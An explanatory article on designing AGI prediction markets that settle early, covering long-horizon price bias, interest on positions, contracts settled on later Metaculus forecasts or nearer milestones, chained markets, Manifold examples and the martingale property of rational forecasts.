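# AGI prediction markets that settle early, on later forecasts or nearer milestones

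## Why a market on AGI might settle before AGI arrives

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out according to a future event. Some people use these markets to bet on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive. A market on AGI is awkward to run because AGI may be decades away and money may matter much less once it arrives. Some designers therefore write contracts that pay sooner, based either on forecasts about AGI made in a chosen year or on nearer achievements in AI. It is unclear how much anyone can learn about AGI from the prices of these contracts, and how much the prices reflect only future opinion.

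### Binary contracts and their prices

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Every buyer of Yes needs a buyer of No on the other side. Someone who bids $0.60 for Yes is offering to trade with anyone who will put up $0.40 for No, since the two stakes together make up the dollar that one of them will collect. Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, both match orders this way, as Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

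The price looks like a probability because traders buy Yes when they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and No when they think it is less likely. A trader who puts the chance at q and buys Yes at price p expects to gain q − p per contract, so if all traders agreed on q, the price would settle there. In practice they disagree, and the price becomes a kind of average of their beliefs. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) analyzes a market whose traders have equal budgets and care only about expected profit. That market clears when p = 1 − F(p), where F(p) is the share of traders whose belief is below p. A price of 0.60 then means that 60% of traders put the chance above 0.60. Their average belief could still be as low as 0.36, if the other 40% rule the event out, or as high as 0.84, if the 60% are certain of it. Under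 other assumptions about traders' appetite for risk, the price is much closer to the average belief. The practical test of the price is calibration, which means that events priced at 0.60 happen about 60% of the time.

Metaculus, whose AGI dates people often quote, is a forecasting site rather than a market. Its users stake their reputation, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* explains. They submit forecasts, which the site scores once the answer is known. Meanwhile, it publishes a "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Users need no counterparty and tie up no money, but this also weakens their incentives. *Mantic Monday*, a 2021 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the scoring worked then. An honest forecast earned the best expected score, but on some questions users gained points however wrong their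 forecasts were, and could collect them by copying the existing median. On a real-money exchange, a trader profits only by knowing better than the other traders. Manifold runs true markets, but in a play currency that users cannot cash out.

### The two Metaculus questions

Two Metaculus questions are the usual reference points for AGI dates. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can do four different things, listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam. It must do well on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by understanding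 the situation. It must also learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without excessive training; the fine print allows less than 100 hours of play to explore all 24 rooms.

The harder question, on the first "general AI system", followed in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* mirrors it and reproduces the tests:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges set out to unmask the machine;
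- assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions;
- a mean accuracy of at least 90% on a large question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covering many academic subjects;
- at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, solved with a single attempt at each.

Again, a single integrated system must do all of this. The question resolves on the earliest of a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Its wording has changed. The Manifold mirror also requires 75% accuracy on every task in the question-and-answer set, a condition missing from the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

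In 2026 Metaculus listed a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second, and both medians have moved by years since the questions opened. Neither question has to close until the end of the 22nd century. Waiting that long costs a forecasting site almost nothing, but it would cost a trader a lot because their money would be tied up until the market settled.

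### Money tied up for years

Here, an outcome contract means one that pays only when AGI has arrived, or has failed to arrive by a set date. If the payout is years away, a trader can know that the price is wrong and still have no reason to correct it. In Maresca's example, a trader can buy Yes at $0.50 and believes the true chance is 0.60, so the expected gain is $0.10, or 20% of the stake. That is an excellent return if the contract pays tomorrow, but only about 3.7% a year if it pays in five years. Over the same five years, a bond yielding 4% would turn the $0.50 into $0.61 with no danger of losing the whole stake, and a diversified portfolio might return 50% or more.

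Page and Clemen turn this into a rule. Let p be the price of Yes, and let b be what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the payout date. A trader should buy Yes only if they believe its probability q is above pb, and No only if they believe q is below 1 − (1 − p)b. Traders whose q falls between these two values stay out. At a price of 0.50, the rule works out as follows:

| Years until payout | Beliefs that keep a trader out, if money earns 4% a year elsewhere | The same, at 10% a year |
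|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.26 to 0.74 | all beliefs |
| 20 | all beliefs | all beliefs |

Once b reaches 2, which takes about 18 years at 4%, two profit-seekers won't trade at any price, even if one is certain that AGI will come and the other is certain that it won't.

Before that point, trading continues, but the price drifts. Suppose the price is 0.80 and traders buy only if they expect to get back at least 1.1 times their stake (b = 1.1). Those with beliefs between 0.78 and 0.88 stay out. This excludes far more would-be buyers of Yes than of No, so for most plausible spreads of belief the price sinks towards 0.50. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) traces the same pull to unequal stakes. Someone who pays $0.20 for a Yes worth $0.22 expects a 10% return, while someone who pays $0.80 for a No worth $0.82 expects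 2.5%. If the wait is long, only the first return may beat what the money could earn elsewhere, so low-priced contracts end up overpriced and high-priced ones underpriced.

Traders can sell their contracts early, though the argument so far assumes they hold them to the end. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who buys a century-long climate contract at 50 cents and sells it at 80 cents ten years later, if a decade of warming has persuaded other people. Resale helps only where evidence arrives gradually. AI progress steadily provides such evidence, so resale works better for a market on AGI than for one on the winner of the 2100 presidential election. But a trader who plans to resell in ten years is betting partly on what other people will believe by then, and some early-settling designs make the contract's payout depend on those later beliefs.

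### Evidence from long-dated markets

Page and Clemen checked their theory against 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange of the 2000s. Contracts priced at 0.20 came true 15.3% of the time and contracts priced at 0.80 came true 87.4% of the time, as would happen if prices were pulled towards 0.50. The distortion was larger for trades made more than 100 days before expiry, and larger still in political markets, where contracts priced at 0.80 came true 92.8% of the time. Some trades took place at extreme prices that the theory rules out, and Page and Clemen suspect that the people left in such markets enjoy gambling or want to influence the published number. The second motive is worrying for a market on AGI, where plenty of people would like to influence the number. The longest market in the sample ran for 649 days, so applying these figures to a 15-year contract is a large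 extrapolation.

The pattern has continued since Intrade closed. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and fitted a slope that equals 1 when prices match the frequency of outcomes and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before. Taken by itself, a slope of 1.32 means that a price of 0.80 corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.86. These results are descriptive, though, and locked-up money cannot explain all of them, because political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% even in the final hour.

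Contracts with almost no doubt about the outcome give better evidence on the cause. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could buy No for about $0.96 on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Few of them can have thought the chance was 4%. They wanted about 4% for tying up their money until the contract paid out. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, therefore treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. They estimated the discount from near-certain contracts at various distances from payout. Such contracts trade further below $1 the longer they have to run, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this effect. The estimated discount may be too large because it may include some remaining doubt about outcomes, but traders plainly do discount for the wait itself.

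Maresca reports much smaller distortions in a simulation where every trader was an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each session had ten agents with $10,000 each, five with a high tolerance for risk and five with a medium one. Each agent saw 200 random draws that gave evidence about the true probability, which Maresca set at 0.05 or 0.95. The agents traded for ten rounds and then put their leftover cash into a safe asset or a risky one. The contract paid after four days or after two years, with or without interest on the stake, and Maresca ran 100 sessions of each combination, 400 in all.

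Without interest, moving the payout from four days to two years widened the average gap between price and truth by 0.72 percentage points. A version of Antweiler's model adapted to the same set-up implied a widening of about 6 points. The delay mainly reduced participation. The agents finished with 74.9% of their wealth in the short market and 16.9% in the long one.

Maresca suggests that earlier studies overstated the bias because distant events really are more uncertain, whereas the simulation gave agents the same information at both horizons. This is a fair criticism of the Intrade figures, but it applies less to Gebele and Matthes, who chose contracts with almost no uncertainty left. The simulation also makes long markets look better than they are in one respect, because Maresca dropped cautious agents after they hardly traded in pilot runs. The two-year horizon is also short compared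 with that of a market on AGI in 2040. On the present evidence, the price in such a market may or may not be strongly biased towards 50%, but there will probably be little money in it, which would make the price easier to manipulate.

### What interest can repair

The obvious remedy is to pay traders a return on their money while they wait. Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. In February 2026, Maresca put the rates at 3.25% for Kalshi and 4% for Polymarket, though Gebele and Matthes report that Polymarket pays interest only on selected long-dated markets. In Maresca's simulation, paying interest recovered 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait and raised the share of their wealth that agents held in the long market from 16.9% to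 61.6%.

Intrade paid a bank rate of interest on balances above $20,000, but the long-horizon bias persisted. Perhaps too few traders qualified, or perhaps the good ones expected to earn far more than a bank rate from short-term trades. The newer schemes pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader who pays $500 for 1,000 contracts earns interest on only $250 if the price halves. When Maresca wrote, no contract longer than about a year and a half had run its full term under the new rules, so there was not yet enough evidence from real markets to tell whether paying interest corrects the bias.

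Even if interest fully compensated traders for tying up their money, a winning bet on AGI might be worth nothing, and so would the interest. AI Impacts observes that markets cannot reward a correct prediction when the event itself prevents the payout. Many people think that human-level AI could lead to human extinction. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 20% chance of leaving nobody alive to spend the money. A Yes contract then has a 48% chance of paying a usable dollar, so the trader will refuse to give $0.50 for it. Great abundance has a similar but milder effect, since an extra dollar means little to someone who already has everything that money can buy. Both effects always lower the price of Yes, while tied-up money pulls prices towards 50% from either side, so no single correction can fix both distortions.

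The size of the effect depends on what traders expect. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, which would lower the 0.60 in the example only to 0.594. A smaller group of 35 expected the world economy to grow about 7.4% a year at that point, which is very fast but would still leave plenty of uses for money. The extinction figure may be too low, because Metaculus points would be worth as little as dollars after extinction, so forecasters who expect extinction gain nothing by predicting it.

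Interest can also compensate traders for waiting through a dispute over whether AGI has arrived, but it doesn't protect them from a wrong ruling. Gebele and Matthes distinguish the moment when the public can tell the outcome from the moment when winners can collect. After an election, the gap may be hours or days. With AGI, people could argue for years over whether the outcome is already clear. The Metaculus tests leave less to argue about, but administrators must still judge whether a Turing test was well designed, and a committee may have to vote. Looser wording can put traders off. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the ruling to agreement among "industry experts", and one commenter wanted to bet on the subject but would not accept biased judges. With strict tests, the risk is that something few people would call AGI passes them.

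### Two ways to settle sooner

Settling a market on later forecasts or nearer milestones brings the payout forward to a date when traders can expect to be alive, solvent and in need of money. It also lets the operator pay out without ruling on whether AGI exists.

A **later-forecast contract** pays according to what a named forecast or market price is on a set future date. For example, a contract might pay $1 on 31 December 2028 if the Metaculus median for the general AI question that day is earlier than 1 January 2032. That median is the settling forecast, the outside number used to determine who wins. Someone who buys Yes can collect in 2028 even if AGI never arrives, and can lose even if it arrives in 2031.

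A **milestone ladder** is a set of contracts on nearer AI achievements, ordered by difficulty and meant to show progress towards AGI. The first contract might be on a score above 97% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, before 2027. The next could be on a robot building the model Ferrari from its instructions before 2029, and the one after that on a system passing the two-hour adversarial Turing test before 2031. Each contract has its own settlement date and depends on something observers can check. Whether the ladder tracks progress towards AGI depends on which achievements its designers chose.

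## Writing a contract that pays on a later forecast

Whoever writes a contract that pays on a later forecast has to choose whose forecast settles it, whether to use a date or a probability, when to read the forecast, and how the payout depends on it. They also have to decide what happens if the forecast no longer exists when it is due to be read.

### The forecast and the reading date

The community prediction on Metaculus is the obvious choice because it is public and has run for years. Metaculus counts only each user's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user renews it or changes the setting. This removes stale opinions on most questions, but the weakly general AI question runs from 2020 to 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. A contract that settles in 2028 may still count forecasts that users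 made in 2020 and forgot, though at a low weight.

A drafter could instead use the price in another market, the median answer in a survey of researchers, or the stated view of one expert. The last two carry an extra risk, because the survey might not be run and the expert might not state a view.

Metaculus users forecast a spread of dates for AGI, so a contract can use either the median date or the probability of arrival before a fixed day. The median is earlier than 1 January 2032 exactly when the combined forecast gives AGI more than a 50% chance of arriving before that day. The probability is often more informative. If it rises from 20% to 35%, a contract on whether the median is earlier than 2032 still pays nothing. A contract that pays in proportion to the date needs a scale, such as ten cents for each year by which the median precedes 2040, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $1.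 Traders also have to allow for the median date tending to move later for as long as AGI fails to arrive.

The choice of day can matter a great deal. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 14 October 2026 in December 2024, 2 May 2027 in July 2025, and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. On the harder question, the median was February 2033 in June 2026 and 8 November 2030 at another point that year. The previous section's example contract, which pays only if the median is earlier than 2032, would lose on the June reading and win on the other.

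Averaging the forecast over several weeks makes the result depend less on one day's news, and anyone trying to manipulate the forecast would have to keep it up for longer. Averaging does little about shifts that last for months. The contract also needs exact start and end times for the averaging period. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time when a question names no time zone, and a contract that settles on Metaculus might as well do the same.

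### Proportional payouts, thresholds and ranges

Suppose the settling forecast is a probability F. A proportional contract pays F dollars, so a forecast of 47.5% pays 47.5 cents. An over/under contract pays $1 if F is above a threshold and nothing otherwise. A third option is to divide the possible values into ranges and sell a contract on each, with only the contract for the range containing F paying out. A proportional contract is the easiest to read because its price is roughly what traders expect F to be, while the price of an over/under contract is only the chance that F will be above the threshold.

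Few people want to trade proportional contracts. Manifold's *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI* was to pay according to the most recent survey at a major AI conference by June 2025. It attracted ten traders. One commenter explained that if realistic answers run from 5% to 35%, the most anyone can win is small compared with their stake. At a price of 0.20, someone who buys No stakes 80 cents to win at most 15. The commenter suggested an over/under market or a set of ranges instead.

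Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. In his example, traders put the chance that the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100 at 50%, and a skilled analyst knows that it is 52%. Buying at 0.50 and selling at 0.52 five years later earns 4% in total, which is hardly worth the trouble. Alexander would let the analyst bet on whether the later price will be below 40%, between 40% and 45%, and so on up to above 60%.

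To see how much this helps, suppose traders expect the later price to average 50% while the analyst expects 52%. Both think it will follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| Contract | Price | Value by the analyst's estimate | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.52 | 4% |
| Over 50% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 31% |
| 50% to 55% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 12% |
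| 55% to 60% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Over 60% | 0.023 | 0.055 | 141% |

Alexander writes that the analyst could double their money. A winning bet on "over 50%" would do that, but the bet loses the whole stake about one time in three. The average return shrinks if the later price is harder to predict, and is 16% for "over 50%" with a standard deviation of ten points. The returns disappear if nobody else adopts the analyst's view within five years. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten warned, amplifying small differences also makes well-informed people lose their money faster when prices temporarily move against them.

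Ranges have two further drawbacks. They spread the same traders over several contracts, so each one trades less, and anyone who wants a single number has to calculate it from the prices. Alexander suggests weighting the midpoint of each range by its price, but the outermost ranges have no obvious midpoint. If "over 60%" trades at 0.40, treating it as 80% instead of 62.5% raises the final number by seven points. A commenter on the Manifold survey market had a similar problem with an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at a 2023 conference. Weighted midpoints gave an average risk of 32%. About half of the respondents had picked the range from 0% to 20%, which counted as 10%, but the commenter suspected that most of them meant something close to zero. Counting them as zero would lower the average to about 27%.

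### A worked trade

Suppose the settling forecast gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within six years, and a trader believes the chance is 70%. The trader can buy an outcome contract at $0.40 and hold it for six years. Its expected payout is $0.70, or 1.75 times the stake, a return of 9.8% a year.

Alternatively, the trader can pay $0.40 for a proportional contract that settles on the forecast in two years' time. What this earns depends on how far other forecasters have moved by then. If they close a quarter of the gap between 40% and 70%, the forecast reaches 47.5% and the contract pays $0.475. That is a gain of 18.75% over two years, or about 9% a year. In general, if the price is p, the trader's belief is q, and others close a share s of the gap in t years, the yearly return is

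(1 + s(q − p)/p)^(1/t) − 1.

The next table varies s. Its last column covers an over/under contract that pays $1 if the forecast ends above 40%. That column assumes that the contract costs $0.50 and that the forecast has a standard deviation of eight points around its expected value.

| Share of the gap closed in two years | Expected forecast | Proportional, return per year | Over 40%, return per year |
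|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 17.3% | 39.3% |
| All | 70% | 32.3% | 41.4% |

The proportional contract beats the outcome contract if others close more than about 27% of the gap in two years. Timing matters just as much, since closing a quarter of the gap earns 18.75% a year if it takes one year but only 4.4% a year if it takes four.

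A cautious trader might still prefer the proportional contract's 9% a year to the outcome contract's 9.8%. By the trader's own estimate, the outcome contract has a 30% chance of paying nothing, while the proportional contract loses only as much as the forecast falls. It also settles after two years. Repeating the trade earns less each time, because each new contract starts from a higher price. If others close a quarter of the remaining gap every two years, a second contract earns 5.8% a year and a third earns 3.9%, which brings the return over all three to about 6.2% a year. The rest of the profit comes only when the outcome is known, and later-forecast contracts don't pay on that.

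The trader therefore needs a view on how quickly opinion will change as well as on AGI. Someone who agrees that the chance is 40%, but expects growing optimism to raise the forecast to 47.5%, earns the same 9% if that happens.

### Chains of markets

A two-year contract needs an outside forecast to settle on, but in a chain of markets, each market except the last settles on the price in the next. In Alexander's version, from November 2021, the last market opens in 2095 and settles on whether the US economy is larger than China's in 2100. A market opened in 2090 settles on the price in the 2095 market, a market opened in 2085 settles on the price in the 2090 market, and so on back to a first market that traders could enter immediately and that would pay out at the end of 2025. If the traders in each market predict the next price without bias, the first market's price is a forecast of the outcome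 in 2100, and nobody has to tie up money for more than a few years.

*Iterative Prediction Markets*, a post on Substack, proposes the same thing with yearly links. Its example is whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. With six and a half years to go, buying No at 0.90 would earn only about 1.5% a year, even though No is a safe bet. So the 2024 market would settle according to whether the 2025 market leans towards Yes or No 30 days after opening, the 2025 market would settle the same way on the 2026 market, and the 2030 market would settle on the facts. The post also suggests letting software create a new link every 30 days. Over six years that would create more than 70 markets, all needing traders.

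A commenter on the post asked exactly how each link pays, and found a problem with either answer. If a link pays $1 when the next price is above 50%, most of the information is lost. Suppose the last market is on whether a die rolled in 2030 will land on six. That market should trade at about 17%, but every earlier market pays only if the next price is above 50%, so they all trade near zero and don't show the true chance. If a link instead pays in proportion to the next price, traders should expect the price of No on faster-than-light travel to rise slowly from 90% to 91% to 92% over the years, which leaves the low yearly return unchanged.

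Arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose everyone is certain that the answer is No, and traders want 4% a year on their money. With six years to run, they will pay at most $0.79 for No in an ordinary outcome contract. In a chain of six one-year proportional links, they will pay up to $0.96 for No in the last link, which pays $1 a year later. The link before it pays only that $0.96, so they will pay at most $0.925 for it, and the limit for the first link is again $0.79. If each link instead pays a full $1 whenever the next price of No is above $0.50, traders will pay up to $0.96 in every link. This removes the discount for the longer wait, but the price also stops reflecting the probability of No. Ranges are a compromise between the two designs. The commenter preferred to have people bet with claims on money payable in 2030, since such a stake loses nothing by waiting until then.

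Alexander raised a different doubt, that traders can already bet on later prices in an ordinary long-dated market because they can resell their positions. Alexander thought the main advantage of a chain was that attaching ranges to each link could magnify small disagreements. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten replied that stock options already do this, since they gain or lose far more in percentage terms than the share price does. One also pointed out that the value of Alphabet's shares depends on dividends that may be 20 to 100 years away, yet buyers and sellers at the time were less than $2 apart on a price of about $2,978. People who plan to hold for a second trade in the same market as people who plan to hold for decades, whereas a chain splits them up. Another commenter noted that traders with large positions in an expiring link could profit by pushing the price of the new one.

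On present evidence, a chain seems worth building only if it uses ranges or thresholds and has enough traders for all its markets. Alexander was less worried about whether the company running the chain would survive until 2095, because traders in the first link need it to last only until that link pays, within the first few years. One commenter would not bet at better than even odds that any existing company would still be running markets in 2100, so the later links may never open.

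A chain of markets that each settle on the next one's price has to end in a market that settles on the outcome, or the prices refer only to one another. Markets that settle on their own price need some other way to reward accuracy. "When will AGI arrive?" has no deadline, so a chain built on it has no natural last market, whereas "Will AGI arrive before 2036?" settles at the start of 2036, or earlier if AGI arrives.

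### Contracts that people have written

Most existing later-forecast contracts on AI are small markets on Manifold, where users trade in mana, the site's play currency. The one most directly tied to an AGI date is an option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025). It resolves Yes if the Metaculus estimate is earlier than 2030 at any point in 2026. The estimate was May 2033 on 24 December 2025, and neither of the two 2026 estimates cited above was earlier than 2030. Because even a brief dip counts, the option should trade higher than one that depends only on the estimate on 31 December. The whole market, which includes dozens of unrelated questions, had 225 traders and a volume of 57,000 mana.

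Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* pays on a sudden jump in a forecast. It copies a Metaculus question, Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, which stood at 80% in October 2024 with 526 forecasters. The forecast is from Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), which asks whether a machine will match graduate students in an exam set by experts. The market resolves Yes if the odds, p/(1 − p), at least triple within any two months in both the community prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", a separate figure that gave more weight to users with better records.

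The higher a forecast already is, the fewer percentage points it must rise to triple the odds. A forecast of 50% would have to reach 75%, but Anthony's question stood at 97.5% in October 2024 and would have to reach only 99.2%. From its November 2025 level of 96%, it would have to reach 98.6%. A contract written to detect a shock may now pay out on a change of two or three points. The Manifold copy traded at 77% in September 2025.

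Another contract settles on a second market's price. Manifold users could bet on whether the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 would raise the price of the site's most popular market on near-term AGI. That market resolves yes if an AI passes a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029. The contract's creator took the price at midnight before the launch as the baseline and promised to compare it with the price about a month later, at an undisclosed time to make rigging harder. A rise of a fraction of a percent would count. According to Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), the model came out on 7 August 2025. In May 2026, about eight months after the contract should have settled, the creator had still not settled it, and it was trading at 11%.

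Betting on one person's forecast leads to arguments about what the person meant. Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) concerned Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. A Yes required a clear public statement that language models released after 3 April 2025 had lengthened Kokotajlo's timeline. The market would resolve No if Kokotajlo said nothing or lengthened the timeline for another reason, such as a war over Taiwan, and it would be cancelled if his statements contradicted each other. Traders asked whether "increase" meant later or sooner, and how much influence was enough. The creator ruled that "slightly influenced" would count and "just barely influenced" would not. In a November reply about a new OpenAI model, Kokotajlo wrote that the group's timelines were now "a bit longer still", and by mid-December the price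 was 90%. A trader holding Yes could still lose if Kokotajlo changed his mind before the end of the year, or if the creator decided that he had not blamed the models clearly enough.

Some contracts can settle on the opinion of whoever wrote them. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* pays Yes if an AI system beats the community prediction before 2026. If none does, and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, the contract pays in proportion to the creator's own credence that somebody could build such a system from existing AI with four months of one engineer's time. The creator promised not to trade, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but later expressed regret about the promise in a comment. The price, 51% in mid-December 2025, combined the chance of an actual result with a guess about the creator's credence. One option in the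 2026 market depends entirely on its creator's opinion, paying whatever probability of AI catastrophe the creator holds at the end of the year.

The two outcome contracts at the bottom of the next table are there for comparison.

| What settles the contract | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in Metaculus odds | 14 | 393 |
| Another market's price after GPT-5 | 46 | 4,100 |
| Kokotajlo's stated timeline | 20 | 578 |
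| The median in a survey of researchers | 10 | 473 |
| AI beating Metaculus, or else the creator's credence | 50 | 7,105 |
| Outcome: weak AGI by the end of 2025 | 268 | 41,000 |
| Outcome: human-machine parity before 2030 | 32 | 1,800 |

The larger of these outcome contracts, the Manifold market on weak AGI from the previous section, quotes a Metaculus date of 18 October 2025 in its description but does not use it to settle. The smaller, Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, uses the same exam as Anthony's question and stood at 74% in May 2026. The comparison is crude because the contracts differ in age, subject and clarity, but it gives no sign that an early payout alone attracts traders. The prices deserve little weight because trading volumes are so small.

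### Clauses for a missing or changed forecast

If AGI arrived before the reading date, Metaculus would resolve its question and there would be no forecast to read. The contract could then pay as if the forecast were 100%, or return everyone's stake. Returning stakes can turn a good trade into a bad one, even though it seems neutral.

Suppose that, in the worked trade, the trader and the other forecasters each think AGI has a constant chance of arriving in any given year, and the others never revise their estimate of that chance. The trader's 70% over six years implies a 33% chance within two. The others' 40% implies that, if two years pass without AGI, they will put the chance for the remaining four at 29%. If early arrival pays $1, the proportional contract is worth 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.29, or about $0.52, to the trader, a return of 14% a year on the $0.40 stake. If early arrival only returns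 the stake, the contract is worth about $0.33, and the trader expects to lose 19% of the stake. The refund pushes the price down because it cancels the trade in exactly the cases where Yes should win. Metaculus warns of a similar distortion in questions that can only resolve Yes or be annulled, where forecasters learn to lean towards Yes.

The source question may also end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question was badly written or one of its assumptions has failed. Forecasting may also stop before the question resolves. The parity question closes to forecasts in 2035 but resolves in 2040, so a contract that settled on its forecast in 2037 would use a number that nobody had been able to update for two years. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which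 waits for the Metaculus question to resolve, can fall back on the average probability in a new poll of AI safety researchers. But someone then has to run the poll and guard against manipulation. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, which settles on a yearly poll of users, reserved the right to throw out results that bots or hackers had tampered with.

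The method of combining forecasts can change too. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, but the jump contract, which runs until 2035, still depends on whether the odds implied by that figure triple. When a question relies on an outside source that changes its method, Metaculus accepts the new figures if the change is minor. If the change is substantial, Metaculus looks for figures produced by the old method or a similar source, and annuls the question if it finds neither. This is a sensible default, but a contract with money on it should be more specific, because the default leaves administrators to decide what counts as minor.

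A contract that covers all of this might pay $1 if Metaculus gives general AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 1 January 2035, taking the average of the community prediction at midnight UTC on each day of December 2028. It would then add the following terms:

- **AGI arrives first.** If Metaculus resolves the question to a date before 2035, the contract pays $1 at once. The payment stands even if Metaculus later corrects the resolution.
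- **The question closes.** If Metaculus closes, annuls or substantially rewrites the question, the operator uses the average over the 30 days before the change. If that happens more than a year before the reading date, the operator uses a successor question named in the contract, if one exists.
- **The method changes.** The operator uses the median of users' latest forecasts, weighted by recency and without bots. If Metaculus stops publishing this figure, the operator recalculates it from individual forecasts where they are available, and otherwise treats the question as closed.
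- **No usable number remains.** The operator pays each side the contract's average trading price over the previous 30 days.

The last term is fairer than returning the original stakes, which would take away the profit of anyone who had bought early and been right so far. But traders who see a cancellation coming can gain by moving the contract's price during those 30 days.

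## What the price means if forecasters update rationally

If the forecasters who settle the contract use all their evidence and update by the rules of probability, a contract on their later probability of AGI pays the same on average as a contract on AGI itself. It also pays out long before anyone knows whether AGI arrives. A contract on their median date doesn't have the same average payout. Even the contract on their probability may settle only a small part of the uncertainty about AGI.

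### Today's probability is the average of later ones

Suppose present evidence supports a 40% chance that AGI, as the source question defines it, will arrive before 2036. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, new evidence is equally likely to have raised forecasters' estimate to 60% or lowered it to 20%. The average of 60% and 20% is 40%, the same as today's estimate. If the average were 45%, today's evidence would already support 45%, and rational forecasters would have moved their estimate there.

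The general proof takes one line. Call the event A, and let s stand for each state of the evidence that could exist on the reading date. In state s the forecast is P(A given s), so its average over all states is

Σ P(s) × P(A given s) = Σ P(A and s) = P(A).

The last step works because the states cover every possibility without overlapping. This is a case of the law of iterated expectations, which holds that the expected value of a later, better-informed expectation equals today's expectation. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is called a martingale.

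If traders care only about average profit, and interest makes up for the wait, they will price a proportional contract at the expected value of the later forecast, which is the probability of AGI. A chain of proportional markets works because the same reasoning applies at each link.

The result depends on three conditions. The forecast must count as 100% if AGI has already arrived, as the draft contract in the previous section provides. On the reading date, the forecasters must know everything today's traders know. The traders must also agree on the probabilities, since people who disagree about AGI will usually also disagree about what the forecast will be.

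A rational forecast can still move in the same direction most of the time. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post that tests the site's forecasts, gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and asking whether a 0 will come up. The probability starts at about 65%. As long as no 0 appears, it falls to 61%, then 57%, then 52%, and eventually to 10% before the last roll. Each day, the next figure will probably be lower, but a 0 would send it to 100%, and the small chance of that large rise exactly balances the large chance of a small fall. Scott Alexander had found it suspicious that one Metaculus forecast fell almost every day. He conceded the point on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022 and credited Gregory Lewis with the correction.

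Forecasts of AGI by a deadline follow the same pattern as the die example. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and a 50% chance of arriving within five years. After two years, there is a 24% chance that it has arrived, in which case the forecast is 100%. Otherwise, the forecast has dropped to 34%, so the average forecast is still 50%.

For this reason, the price of an over/under contract can be far from the probability of AGI. In the example just given, a contract that pays if the forecast is above 50% in two years is worth only 24 cents. The draft contract from the previous section also uses a 50% threshold. If it traded at 0.60, the probability of AGI could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. It would be about 30% if the only possible final forecasts were zero and just above 50%, and 80% if they were 50% and 100%. Selling contracts on ranges of the forecast,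 instead of on a single threshold, reduces this uncertainty. If every range is ten points wide, their prices together determine the probability of AGI to within ten points.

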